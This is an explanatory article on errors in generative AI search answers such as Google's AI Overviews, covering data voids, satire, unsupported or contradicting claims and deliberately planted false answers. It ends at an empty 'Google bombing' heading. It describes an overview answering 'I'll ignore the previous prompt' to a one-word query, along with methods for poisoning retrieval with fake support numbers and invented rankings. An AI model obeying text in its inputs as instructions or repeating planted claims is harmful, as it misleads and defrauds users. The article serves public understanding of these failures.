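# Failures of generative AI search answers: errors, harms and incident reporting

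## How a generative search answer is produced

A generative search answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search query, usually based on web pages that a search engine has just found, with links to them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next; ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. For most of their history, search engines replied to a query with a ranked list of links. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others now offer a written answer above that list or instead of it. Many of these answers are right, but some are false, including some about medicines, money or a named person's reputation.

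The best-documented type of generative search answer is the AI Overview, which Google shows on its ordinary results page without the user asking for it. Google launched it in the United States in May 2024, and within weeks users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, some real and some faked. The feature still spread to over 200 countries by mid-2025, according to *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025).

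### The main products and their reach

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *I/O 2026* (2026) that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Google had earlier reported more than a billion in March 2025, 1.5 billion that May and over 2 billion that July. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) still gave the 2.5 billion figure.

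Google's second product of this kind, AI Mode, began as a separate tab in Search. Users can ask follow-up questions there, and the model answers far more queries than AI Overviews do. It passed 1 billion monthly users within a year. Pichai reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that Google has since combined the two into one search experience. The distinction between them is therefore less clear than it was when researchers took most of their measurements. Google also runs a chatbot, the Gemini app, which had passed 1 billion monthly users by October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

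The other relevant products are OpenAI's ChatGPT search; Microsoft's Copilot, which works with the Bing search engine; Perplexity, a search service that replies in prose with citations; and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. People choose to use these products, whereas AI Overviews appear in ordinary Google searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) suspect that many readers do not realise a machine wrote the overviews.

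Audience figures for the search answers of these four are harder to find. ChatGPT's total audience is not a good substitute, because many of its replies involve no search. Google's figures count people rather than answers, so someone who saw one AI Overview in a month counts the same as someone who saw three hundred.

### One query, step by step

Google's guidance for website owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which can also illustrate the steps here.

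Google decides for each query whether to show an AI Overview. According to its *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews "often don't trigger". Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) gives two conditions for showing one. The answer should add something to the ordinary results, and Google's systems should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The lawn query probably qualifies, since a good reply draws on several sources. Google tries to keep AI Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and to limit them on data voids, which are queries for which the web has little or no reliable material.

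Google's stated policy on news has become looser. Shortly after the 2024 launch, Google wrote that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news. Its March 2025 description said only that they "may not appear" where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical. Two months later, a new edition, *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), dropped that line and noted only that AI Overviews do not appear on every query. The omission leaves the public without a stated rule on breaking news, though it does not prove that the systems changed.

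Outsiders also cannot check the rest of the policy directly, because Google publishes no thresholds or list of excluded topics, as Xu and colleagues point out. They ran tens of thousands of searches to infer when AI Overviews appear, and found them far more often on questions than on strings of keywords.

The next step, retrieval, selects the web pages the model will write from. Google described this step and the ones after it in November 2026 in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. For an AI Overview, the system takes the ranked results for the query, checks that they are relevant, and passes extracts from them, called snippets, to the model. If a gardening page recommends a herbicide in one paragraph and warns pet owners against it in another, the snippet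 may include only the recommendation.

The model may also run related searches, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, Google's examples of possible extra searches include "remove weeds without chemicals" and others on herbicides and prevention. Nikola Todorovic, a Google search director, explained on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that the searches run in parallel and the model merges their results into one answer.

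Fan-out may explain why AI Overviews cite sites that are missing from the first page of results. Google describes AI Overviews as backed by "top web results", yet Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in them did not appear among the first-page results for the same query. They conclude that the feature has its own source pool and prioritises sources differently from Google's ranking. They may be right, but fan-out could produce the same gap without a separate ranking, because a page that ranks first for "remove weeds without chemicals" could easily miss the first page for the original query. Under either explanation, a user who reads only the first page of results does not see every source behind the answer.

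The retrieval system behind AI Mode is disputed. PPC Land reports that experiments by the agency DEJAN in May 2025 suggested it uses FastSearch, which returns results faster than full Search but of lower quality. Google has not confirmed this. If DEJAN is right, Google's assurance that its answers rest on its core ranking systems is weaker for AI Mode than it sounds.

A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes the answer from the retrieved material. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model can combine details from different pages, such as the name of a herbicide from one and the time of year from another, in a sentence that appears on neither.

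In the account that Schwartz quotes, the model writes the response using the web results and then cites pages that support it, which Google calls corroboration. The systems choose which links to display by balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. A link beside a sentence therefore marks a page that the system rated as supporting that sentence. This is weaker evidence than a scholar's footnote, which records where the scholar got the claim. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*, notes that some links do not lead to an outside website.

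After automatic checks, the answer appears at or near the top of the page, above the ordinary results, though Xu and colleagues sometimes found Google's own advertisements above it. Google shortens long answers until the user clicks "Show more", so a caution in the last paragraph may stay hidden.

### Links, featured snippets and chatbots

The list of links under an AI Overview comes from an older process. Google ranks pages by factors such as the meaning of the query, the relevance and quality of the content, and how usable the page is. A ranked list links to pages without adding claims about the subject. It can rank a bad page highly, but the user sees whose page it is, opens two or three, and may notice that they disagree. With a generative answer, the model compares the sources, and the answer can leave out disagreements between them.

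For years before 2024, Google had put direct answers called featured snippets at the top of its results. A featured snippet is a passage copied from a single web page and shown in a box with a link to that page. It can be wrong because the page is wrong or because the passage means something else in context, but readers can click the link to see the passage where a person or organisation published it. Readers may not be able to check an AI Overview this way, because its sentences may not appear anywhere else.

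The two features can appear together and contradict each other. Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found both features on the same results page in 22% of cases. In a third of those cases, the two gave inconsistent information. That figure does not show which one was wrong.

A chatbot that answers from memory composes its reply from patterns it learned in training, without retrieving any web pages. Researchers call an invented fact in such a reply a hallucination. ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok can search the web for one question and answer the next from memory in the same conversation.

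Google argued in 2024 that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" the way other language-model products might, because the model writes from search results and shows only what top results support. The company wrote that errors usually come from misreading a query, misreading a nuance on a web page, or a lack of good pages on the subject. It described the accuracy of AI Overviews as "on par" with that of featured snippets but gave no rate for either.

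The argument is reasonable, since a model given the right page is less likely to invent an answer. But it covers only invention, and each of the reasons on Google's own list also leads to a wrong answer for the reader. Grounding doesn't eliminate invention either. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models still hallucinated and cited wrongly when working from web pages. Google itself warns that AI Mode may in rare cases "confidently present information that is inaccurate".

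Google says it also sets a higher bar for sources on queries about health or money, which it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, and often adds advice to consult an expert. If a query suggests the user may be at risk of self-harm, AI Mode should show links and existing search features instead of a written answer. The company says it also trains AI Mode's model by rewarding statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the retrieved material.

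In the 2024 post, Google reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Those violations are answers with harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content. An ordinary false statement, such as a wrong date, would not normally count, so the number does not measure how often the answers are wrong.

### Four kinds of fault

People who call an AI answer "wrong" may mean that it is false, that its sources do not support it, that it is true but misleading, or that it led to harm. An answer can have one of these problems without the others. In an invented example, someone searches for "what time does Harrow Lane Pharmacy close on Sunday". The shop closes at 4 p.m. and its prescription counter at 1 p.m., and the pharmacy's website gives both times.

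| Answer | Linked page | What happens | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| It closes at 6 p.m. | An old directory entry that gives 6 p.m. | The reader phones first and learns the right time | False |
| The shop closes at 4 p.m. and the counter at 1 p.m. | A history of the pharmacy, with no opening hours | The reader arrives in good time | Unsupported |
| It closes at 4 p.m. | The pharmacy's website | The reader wants a prescription, but happens to go at noon | True but misleading |
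| The shop closes at 4 p.m. and the counter at 1 p.m. | The pharmacy's website | A burglar reads it and breaks in at five | Leads to harm |

The answer in the top row is false even though its source fully supports it, so checking the answer against the linked source would not reveal the error.

A claim is unsupported if the cited pages do not back it, even if it is true. Xu and colleagues separate claims that the cited page contradicts from claims that it never addresses. Readers who check the page can notice a contradiction, but if they find nothing about the claim, they may think they missed the relevant paragraph.

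Misleading answers are harder to define because whether an answer misleads depends on what the reader wanted to know. For someone buying toothpaste, "4 p.m." is a good answer. Google's list of AI Mode's limitations includes a related case, in which the questions "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different answers. Each answer could be accurate in every sentence and still give the reader only one side.

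Harm depends on more than the text of an answer. The burglar's answer was correct, complete and properly sourced. More often, harm would accompany another fault. If the reader in the third row needs insulin and arrives at three, a true sentence with a good source has made them miss a dose.

Each fault requires different evidence. To find a false answer, a checker has to compare it with a reliable source other than the cited page. To find an unsupported answer, the checker needs only the answer and its links, so this fault is the easiest to count in bulk. Finding a misleading answer requires someone who knows the subject and can guess what the user wanted. To establish harm, someone has to trace the reader and show that the answer caused what happened.

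## Where wrong answers come from

A false answer can start at any step between the user's query and the finished text. Google may misread the query, retrieve a joke or an old page, or garble a good page while summarising it. These errors need different remedies, since a filter against satire won't stop the model from adding a false sentence of its own. Outsiders cannot see the extracts the model worked from, so they usually infer the cause by comparing the answer with the pages it links to, though Google has confirmed the cause in a few cases.

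### Misread queries

On May 22, 2026, a user on X noticed that Google had stopped defining the word "disregard". The AI Overview at the top of the page read "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh", according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026). The site's staff got similar replies for "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget", and adding "definition" to the query didn't help. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reported that the page still included a Merriam-Webster definition, pushed down by a large block of white space.

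Google told both sites that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix. Its head of search later confirmed that the system had treated "ignore" as a command, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026). This probably happened because Google's instructions, the user's query and the retrieved extracts all reach the model as text. The model does not always tell them apart, and a query that is a single imperative verb looks very much like an instruction.

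A related case followed in June, when a Reddit user apparently searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a personal reply. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) treats it as the same pattern.

These answers are obviously wrong. A misreading is much harder to notice when it leads to a fluent answer to a slightly different question, such as the adult dose when the user asked about a child's.

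### Data voids and satire

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, after a year of testing with volunteers under the name Search Generative Experience (SGE). Before the launch, Google had asked testers to provoke failures, evaluated samples of typical queries and tried the feature on a share of live traffic. Users still found errors within days. One answer described running with scissors as good cardio exercise. Another suggested adding more oil to a cooking-oil fire, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024).

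One of the most famous wrong answers was a reply to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Fortune (2024) quotes a version of it: "Eating the right rocks can be good for you because they contain minerals". The text apparently came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

In its account of the launch, Google called this a data void because practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious pages addressed it. But a geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and the AI Overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

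A search engine can only rank pages that exist. Nobody had much reason to publish a careful page on why people should not eat rocks, so there was no serious page to rank above The Onion's joke about eating them. The joke had also been republished on a geology company's site. Many readers know The Onion is satire, but the same text on that site looks more like information about rocks.

New data voids keep appearing because people ask new things. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, said in The Atlantic's *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About* (2023) that 15% of each day's searches were new to Google. Good pages presumably exist for most of these searches, but not all, and some people deliberately fill the gaps to cheat or persuade.

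The wording of a query can also lead into a data void, even on a topic that the web covers well. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, studied this in Australia with two conspiracy theories. Believers in "chemtrails" think aircraft condensation trails are part of a large programme to change the weather or climate. Believers in the other theory see 15-minute cities, a planning idea in which people live close to shops and services, as an elite plan to monitor and control residents.

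The researchers wrote general queries on each topic and others that reflected the conspiratorial beliefs, using online forums and Google Trends as models. For a week in January 2026, they collected the first page of Google's results. They then compared the AI Overviews, the sources the Overviews linked to and the ordinary links.

Most overviews for conspiratorial queries rejected the theory, though often by doing little more than labelling it "misinformation". The answers on chemtrails rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. Google had demoted bad results on that topic after researchers criticised it in 2015. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The wording of a query mattered most when it used a lesser-known story or a loaded term, such as "15 minute city segregation".

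One overview for the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" included the statement that "the control aspect is where critics focus their backlash". This is arguably true, since critics do complain about control, but it is misleading because it omits that the complaint rests on a false story.

Google replied that AI Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This matching may also cause the errors. City planners seldom describe 15-minute cities as segregation, so a query with that word probably matches pages by people who believe the theory. The 12.5% figure comes from one topic, one week and queries that the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of what ordinary users see. The ordinary search results also had problems, including links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

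### Forum jokes

The most widely shared error of the 2024 launch was an AI Overview about cheese that slides off pizza. It suggested adding an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce "to give it more tackiness". The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the idea to an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called fucksmith, who favoured Elmer's school glue and promised "a little unique flavor". Futurism's *In Deep Dish* noted that the thread's top comment, "Too much sauce, bro", was a sensible answer.

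The web had good material on this problem, so this was not a data void. The joke looked like useful advice because it addressed the exact problem and named an ingredient. A person reading the thread also sees the username, the other replies and the remark about flavour, but an extract of a sentence or two may include none of these.

Google still has reasons to use forums. It calls them a source of "authentic, first-hand information", and a home cook may well know more than any official body about how to stop cheese from sliding. Google also pays Reddit $60 million a year, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*.

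Xu and colleagues found that in spring 2026, platforms without strong editorial moderation, such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, accounted for 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. For health queries, the share in AI Overviews was 10.7%. There are no comparable figures from May 2024, so it is unclear how much of the difference between AI Overviews and the first page comes from changes Google made after the glue answer.

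### Google's fixes and the return of the glue

About two weeks after the launch, Google acknowledged that some "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" overviews had appeared. It also said that many screenshots were faked, including some that showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. Other people had typed nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Screenshots can therefore be unreliable evidence, but Google itself confirmed the rocks answer and the use of forum advice about glue.

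Google announced more than a dozen technical changes and described some of them. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an AI Overview, and it limited the use of satire and humour. It also limited user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. It restricted AI Overviews on queries where they were not helpful, and made further refinements for health queries. Google prefers changes that cover broad sets of queries to fixing single answers.

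AI Overviews appeared in 11% of search results by mid-June, down from 27% early in the rollout, according to an estimate cited by Android Authority. Showing fewer answers reduces the number of errors but does not by itself make the remaining answers more accurate.

That June, Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". The AI Overview recommended glue again, this time citing news articles about the first glue answer. Publicity had produced many new pages that mocked the advice and contained the words "glue", "pizza" and a quantity. Limits on satire and forum posts would not have helped, because the sources were now news sites. The query also made a wrong answer more likely because its wording implied that some glue belongs on a pizza.

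When Android Authority repeated the search, it got a featured snippet instead of an AI Overview. The snippet took its suggestion of "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news article, so the copied text had lost its context in the same way as the generated text.

Google seems to have loosened at least one restriction since then. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reported in October that AI Overviews often appear when Google can't match a query to specific web pages or detects a possible typo. One such reply suggests the message "might have been a typo or random keyboard input". This is harmless, and more useful than an empty page. But in 2024 Google handled nonsensical queries by showing no AI Overview, whereas now the system has to detect that it has nothing to report as it generates its reply.

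### Outdated pages

A page that was accurate when published can give the wrong answer to the same question a year later. In 2026, an AI Overview said the March 15 Oscars ceremony would end at around 10:30 p.m. Eastern. Xu and colleagues, who checked the claims in thousands of AI Overviews against the cited pages, found no source with an end time for that ceremony. One page gave 10:30 p.m. as the end time of the 2025 ceremony, and another said that ceremonies generally last three and a half hours.

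The model had apparently combined last year's time with this year's date. This was a reasonable guess and may have been close, but the overview presented it as the schedule. The researchers labelled the claim "vague", a category they counted as consistent with the sources. Checking answers against their links can therefore miss this kind of mistake.

Old and new pages about an annual event share most of their words, so matching by relevance may not separate them. The same applies to pages about prices, opening hours and tax rules. Google's index holds signals about how fresh a page is, as Schwartz reported, but someone can update a page and leave last year's figure in it.

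### Sources that are themselves AI-written

Nine months before the 2024 launch, SGE was already repeating another chatbot's mistake. In August 2023, Futurism's *Google's Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023) reported that Google was showing users the false claim that no African country begins with K. The claim appeared in a featured snippet on the ordinary results page, and SGE paraphrased it: "The closest is Kenya, which starts with a 'K' sound".

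Both had drawn on a ChatGPT conversation posted on Emergent Mind, a site that teaches people about AI, including its flaws. By November, The Atlantic found the snippet still in place, but Google was now quoting Hacker News, a message board where a user had quoted Emergent Mind. A reader who compared the two pages would have found that they agreed, but only because both had copied the same chatbot.

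The error lasted because Google chose not to remove it by hand. Nayak said the company suppresses snippets that break its policies, but if a snippet is untrue and harmless, Google leaves it up and works on the underlying problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, lists the case as Incident 609.

AI-written pages have since become common among cited sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) audited ChatGPT with web search, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity by asking each one 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment through its ordinary user interface. Most of the questions came from real conversations with AI search tools, and the environmental ones came from users of a climate chatbot. The 2,848 replies cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram,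 a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

Pangram classed about 16% of the readable pages as AI-generated. Copilot cited such pages most often, at 27.8% of its sources, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. The figures for the four products are shares of all cited pages, including those the researchers could not read, so they are likely to be too low and can't be compared directly with the 16%.

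The result depends heavily on the detector, Pangram. It made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by AI. The researchers also tested it on 105 news site articles that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it classified 31% of them as human-written. If AI did write all of those articles, the true share of AI-written pages among cited sources is higher than 16%. But Pangram may also flag pages whose human authors used AI only to tidy the prose. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages for disclosures of AI use, which might have settled this, but found none.

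A page written by AI is not necessarily false. The flagged pages included some on government and United Nations sites, and the audit did not test whether they were accurate. It also covered the Gemini chatbot rather than AI Overviews. The audit shows that these products often base answers on text that may contain another model's errors, without telling the reader.

Websites have little incentive to label AI-generated text. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* that Google now tells site owners to "manually factcheck and review" all AI-generated content before they publish it. If owners comply, fewer errors will enter the web, but a search engine cannot easily tell which sites have checked their content.

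### Facts merged across people or companies

In 2023 Caroline Mimbs Nyce, a reporter for The Atlantic, asked Google's SGE who her husband was, a query that Google's search box tended to suggest when she typed her name. She is not married. SGE replied that she had married her uncle and linked to her grandfather's obituary, which contains no such claim.

An obituary typically names many relatives in a few lines, and the model seems to have misstated how two of them were related. Google's representative called the query a "false premise" search, a type known to cause problems. The question presupposes a husband, and the model should have said that the pages mention none, but it named another man from those pages instead.

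Some wrong answers come from entity conflation, the merging of facts about different people or companies into one false statement. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes how this can happen even when no source is false. Suppose a town has two men called Martin Hale, one a dentist and the other a convicted fraudster. A search for the name retrieves pages about both. If the model treats them as one man, the answer describes a dentist convicted of fraud.

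When an answer confuses a dentist called Martin Hale with a fraudster of the same name, each half of the sentence can have a sound source. A reader who clicks the links will find both a dentist and a fraudster called Martin Hale, and may become more convinced that the answer is right. Breaking the answer into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can test alone, may not reveal the error either, because the mistake is treating two men as one. Such errors can damage a person's reputation. A German court has held Google liable for false AI Overview answers in a case involving publishers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

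### Statements that no source makes

An AI Overview in the study by Xu and colleagues stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller. The pages it cited named the festival's official site, StubHub and others, but none mentioned AXS.

A claim that does not appear in the linked sources may still be true. The model could have learned it in training or found it on a retrieved page that Google did not link to. Readers cannot tell these possibilities apart, and nothing shows them that the claim came from somewhere other than the sources beside it.

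In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) measured how often a model makes claims that its cited sources don't support. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2,100 medical, economic and general questions and told it to support its claims with YouTube videos. Three other language models then compared each of 11,943 claims with the transcript, title and description of the video it cited. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on how strict the judging model was.

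Few of these claims flatly contradicted the video. More often, Gemini added a precise detail that the video lacked, or stated something with more certainty or wider scope than the speaker did. Claims were also more likely to lack support when their wording differed from the video's. The researchers suspect that the model fills in details from its training and then cites the video for the whole claim. Readers are unlikely to notice this kind of error because an exact percentage makes a sentence sound better informed.

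The judging models were given only text, so they could have rejected a claim based on something shown in the video. Google has since brought Gemini 4 into Search, and the rate for the newer model may differ.

An overstated answer can also attribute a claim to the wrong person. When The Atlantic asked SGE why the singer Joe Jonas and the actor Sophie Turner had divorced, its answer included "Turner said Jonas was too controlling". Turner had made no such public statement. SGE had attributed to her an anonymous rumour from Us Weekly.

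### Statements that contradict the cited page

NASA's Artemis II mission took astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. An AI Overview described it as "a crewed mission that orbits the Moon". According to the page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon and would not "even go into lunar orbit".

A spacecraft in orbit circles the Moon repeatedly and needs an engine burn to leave, while one on a flyby passes behind the Moon once and heads home. In everyday English, "orbits" and "loops around" have similar meanings, and a model summarizing a page can easily swap one for the other. In this case, the model used the word that the source had explicitly ruled out.

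Retrieval had worked, since the page was relevant and correct. A reader could have caught the error by opening the link, but someone who read only the overview had no reason to suspect it.

### Why better sources are not enough

Better retrieval would have prevented the rocks, glue and Kenya answers, where the model repeated content from a bad page, but not the Artemis error, where the model already had a good page.

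In Futurism's 2023 tests, SGE retrieved sound sources but still wrote wrong answers. Asked for North American countries beginning with M, it listed Mexico, followed by El Salvador, Greenland, the United States and others, with links to sites including Wikipedia and the US Geological Survey. Its list of African countries beginning with B ended with Kenya. The pages held all the necessary facts, so a more authoritative list of countries would not have helped. The task required sorting names by their first letter, which language models of that period did poorly because they process text in chunks that usually span several letters.

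Good sources can also disagree. An AI Overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, matching a Netflix page, while The Hollywood Reporter gave 2023. Adding a third reputable page does not settle the matter, because someone still has to decide which date answers the question or tell the reader about both.

Xu and colleagues report that the credibility of an AI Overview's sources is largely independent of how faithfully the overview reflects them. They conclude that more careful sourcing won't be enough to remove unsupported claims, some level of which they regard as inherent in today's generative AI. Their finding concerns only whether an answer matches its sources. Google's work on sources is still worthwhile, because a faithful summary of a good page is far more likely to be true than a faithful summary of a joke.

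Fixing the remaining errors requires changes to the writing step. A system could stay closer to the wording of its sources, which the video study suggests would help, or check each sentence against the retrieved text and delete any that the text doesn't support. But an answer that only repeats its sources is close to a featured snippet and can't combine several pages, which is the main reason to generate an answer. A check against the sources would catch "orbits the Moon" but not the advice to eat rocks.

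## False answers planted by fraudsters and propagandists

Some people deliberately publish false statements in the hope that a chatbot or an AI Overview will repeat them. The glue and rocks answers, by contrast, came from jokes that were not written to fool a search engine.

Planting a false answer relies on ordinary retrieval and requires no access to Google's or OpenAI's computers. Someone posts a false claim on a website, a social media profile or a message board. When a user asks a closely matching question, the system finds the claim and the model restates it. This works best in a data void, a subject that few other pages cover. On a subject like Plato's main ideas, so many pages agree that one false page makes little difference.

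A generated answer is also more useful to a deceiver than a link. With ten links, the user has to choose the false page, open it and believe it. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain explained that someone who reads on his own website that he is a champion may suspect him of bias, but an AI Overview presents the same claim under Google's name. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that search consultant Lily Ray calls this a "one true answer" world.

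People also use search engines to check stories they already doubt, and a false answer can remove the suspicion that might have protected them.

### The fake 49ers player

On August 25, 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon announced charges of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud against Daejon Love, 35, and Taylor Jamie Chan, 18 (*Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged*, 2026). From February 2022, Love allegedly met women through dating apps and posed as a rich property investor or an American football player for the San Francisco 49ers. Chan allegedly posed as his financial adviser, and the two allegedly collected money for investments that did not exist.

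Investigators have identified 26 victims and traced about $1.3 million, and the FBI believes there are many more victims. None of the victims it interviewed reported getting any returns. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that the National Football League (NFL) and the 49ers told investigators they had never employed Love.

Love has since been indicted for wire fraud conspiracy, according to CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted*, though prosecutors have not yet proved the charges. In October he was in custody awaiting a December trial, according to KPRC AM 950's *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026).

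Some victims became suspicious and looked Love up online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court filing in which investigators wrote that, because of his false social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". The quoted passage does not name a product, and the prosecutors' press release does not mention AI or search engines.

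Love himself is the source for Google's involvement. The Los Angeles Times reviewed an Instagram post in which he showed an AI Overview naming him as a 49ers receiver. Defector's *Daejon Love Will Go Down As A Scammer For The Ages* (2026) reports that he insists in the video that the claim is Google's, not his own.

Screenshots from a man accused of faking bank balances would be weak evidence on their own, but these are more credible because investigators describe the same kind of answer in the filing and explain where it came from. It is unclear from the published accounts how many victims searched, which tools they used or whether anyone sent money because of an AI answer. The alleged scheme began more than two years before AI Overviews launched, so some women may have paid before the feature existed.

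Love allegedly also used custom helmets, prop money, bought followers and an app that showed a balance above $30 million, according to Revolt. The FBI says three videos from his iCloud account were shared about 185 times, including with alleged victims. The AI answers were probably a small part of the deception, though they may have mattered most to the women who had begun to doubt him.

Harrison Dupré's headline calls the AI Overviews "poisoned", which suggests that Love meant to manipulate them. The quoted passage supports the weaker claim that his posts led the tools to misidentify him. He may have written the posts only for women to see, then noticed that Google had picked them up.

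Daejon Love's name was probably a data void, a search term with few relevant results. Nobody else had much reason to write about him as a football player, so a search for him would mostly have found his own posts. The 49ers' official roster contradicted him only by leaving him out, so a system looking for pages that match his name could easily miss it.

A woman named Cara checked the 49ers roster, according to TMZ's *Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast* (2026). When she asked Love why he wasn't on it, he sent a five-minute voice message claiming a thumb injury had kept him from passing the team's medical. She says she later refused to send him $1,000.

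### Fake customer-service numbers

In 2025, Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's telephone number in its app, so he searched Google and, he says, called a number highlighted in an AI Overview. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and pickup points and offered to waive some fees, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day he found two bogus charges on his credit card. He cancelled the card and the charges were reversed, according to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025).

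The newspaper's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, found that Google and ChatGPT both gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Their finding makes Rivlin's account more convincing because it does not depend on his memory of one results page.

In a typical version of this scam, criminals post their own phone number on review sites and message boards and describe it as a company's help line. If they post it often enough, several sites can seem to confirm it. Comparing sources, normally a good way to catch errors, fails here because the same people may have written all of them.

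Some companies have no support phone number. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery delivery service, who called a supposed support line and was asked to share the phone's screen and accept a request for money. The customer then learned that the company offers support only by chat. To answer correctly, the system had to reject the premise of the query, as with the question about the reporter's husband, and say that no such number exists.

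Android Authority found another complaint from a Reddit user, and the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) summarises reports of financial losses. These accounts show that the problem affected more than one person and more than one company. They don't include the total number of victims, the total losses, or the share of phone number searches that return a false number.

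Criminals were getting fake support numbers into Google's results before AI Overviews existed, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, warned about the scam on its podcast. AI Overviews gave these numbers another place to appear, and the format encourages users to dial without opening a page.

Ray and Blumenthal say Google already has databases of vetted business information and should take phone numbers only from them. Ray would also turn off AI Overviews for searches for those numbers. Both proposals seem sensible, because a phone number only needs to be looked up, and having a language model rewrite it adds little.

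### Journalists' tests with invented facts

Germain tested how easily one person could plant a claim. In early 2026 he published a ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists on his little-visited personal website. He put himself first, citing an imaginary contest in South Dakota, and filled the list with invented people and real colleagues who had agreed to take part. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to Germain and Ticong.

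Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. During the Scientific American interview, host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them on her own device. The AI Overview named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and an Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. Her search is useful evidence because someone other than Germain ran it without preparation.

Both subjects were nearly perfect data voids. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search-trend data for hot-dog-eating journalists is a flat line. The tests prove that planting false answers can work on a question nobody asks. They do not establish a success rate, and they provide little evidence about questions on which many good pages compete.

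Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming that she had won a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support by then, from blog posts and from his own BBC article, even though that article said the claim was false. If he is right, exposing the false claim strengthened it, much as news reports about the pizza glue answer became the source for the second glue answer.

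Companies have better reasons than Germain to try this. He described a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. The figure measures self-promotion rather than falsehood, because such a post may be honest about who wrote it and the company may deserve the ranking. Germain also found worse examples, including financial advice taken from sponsored content and an answer about a medical product that drew on a fake study.

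### Google bombing

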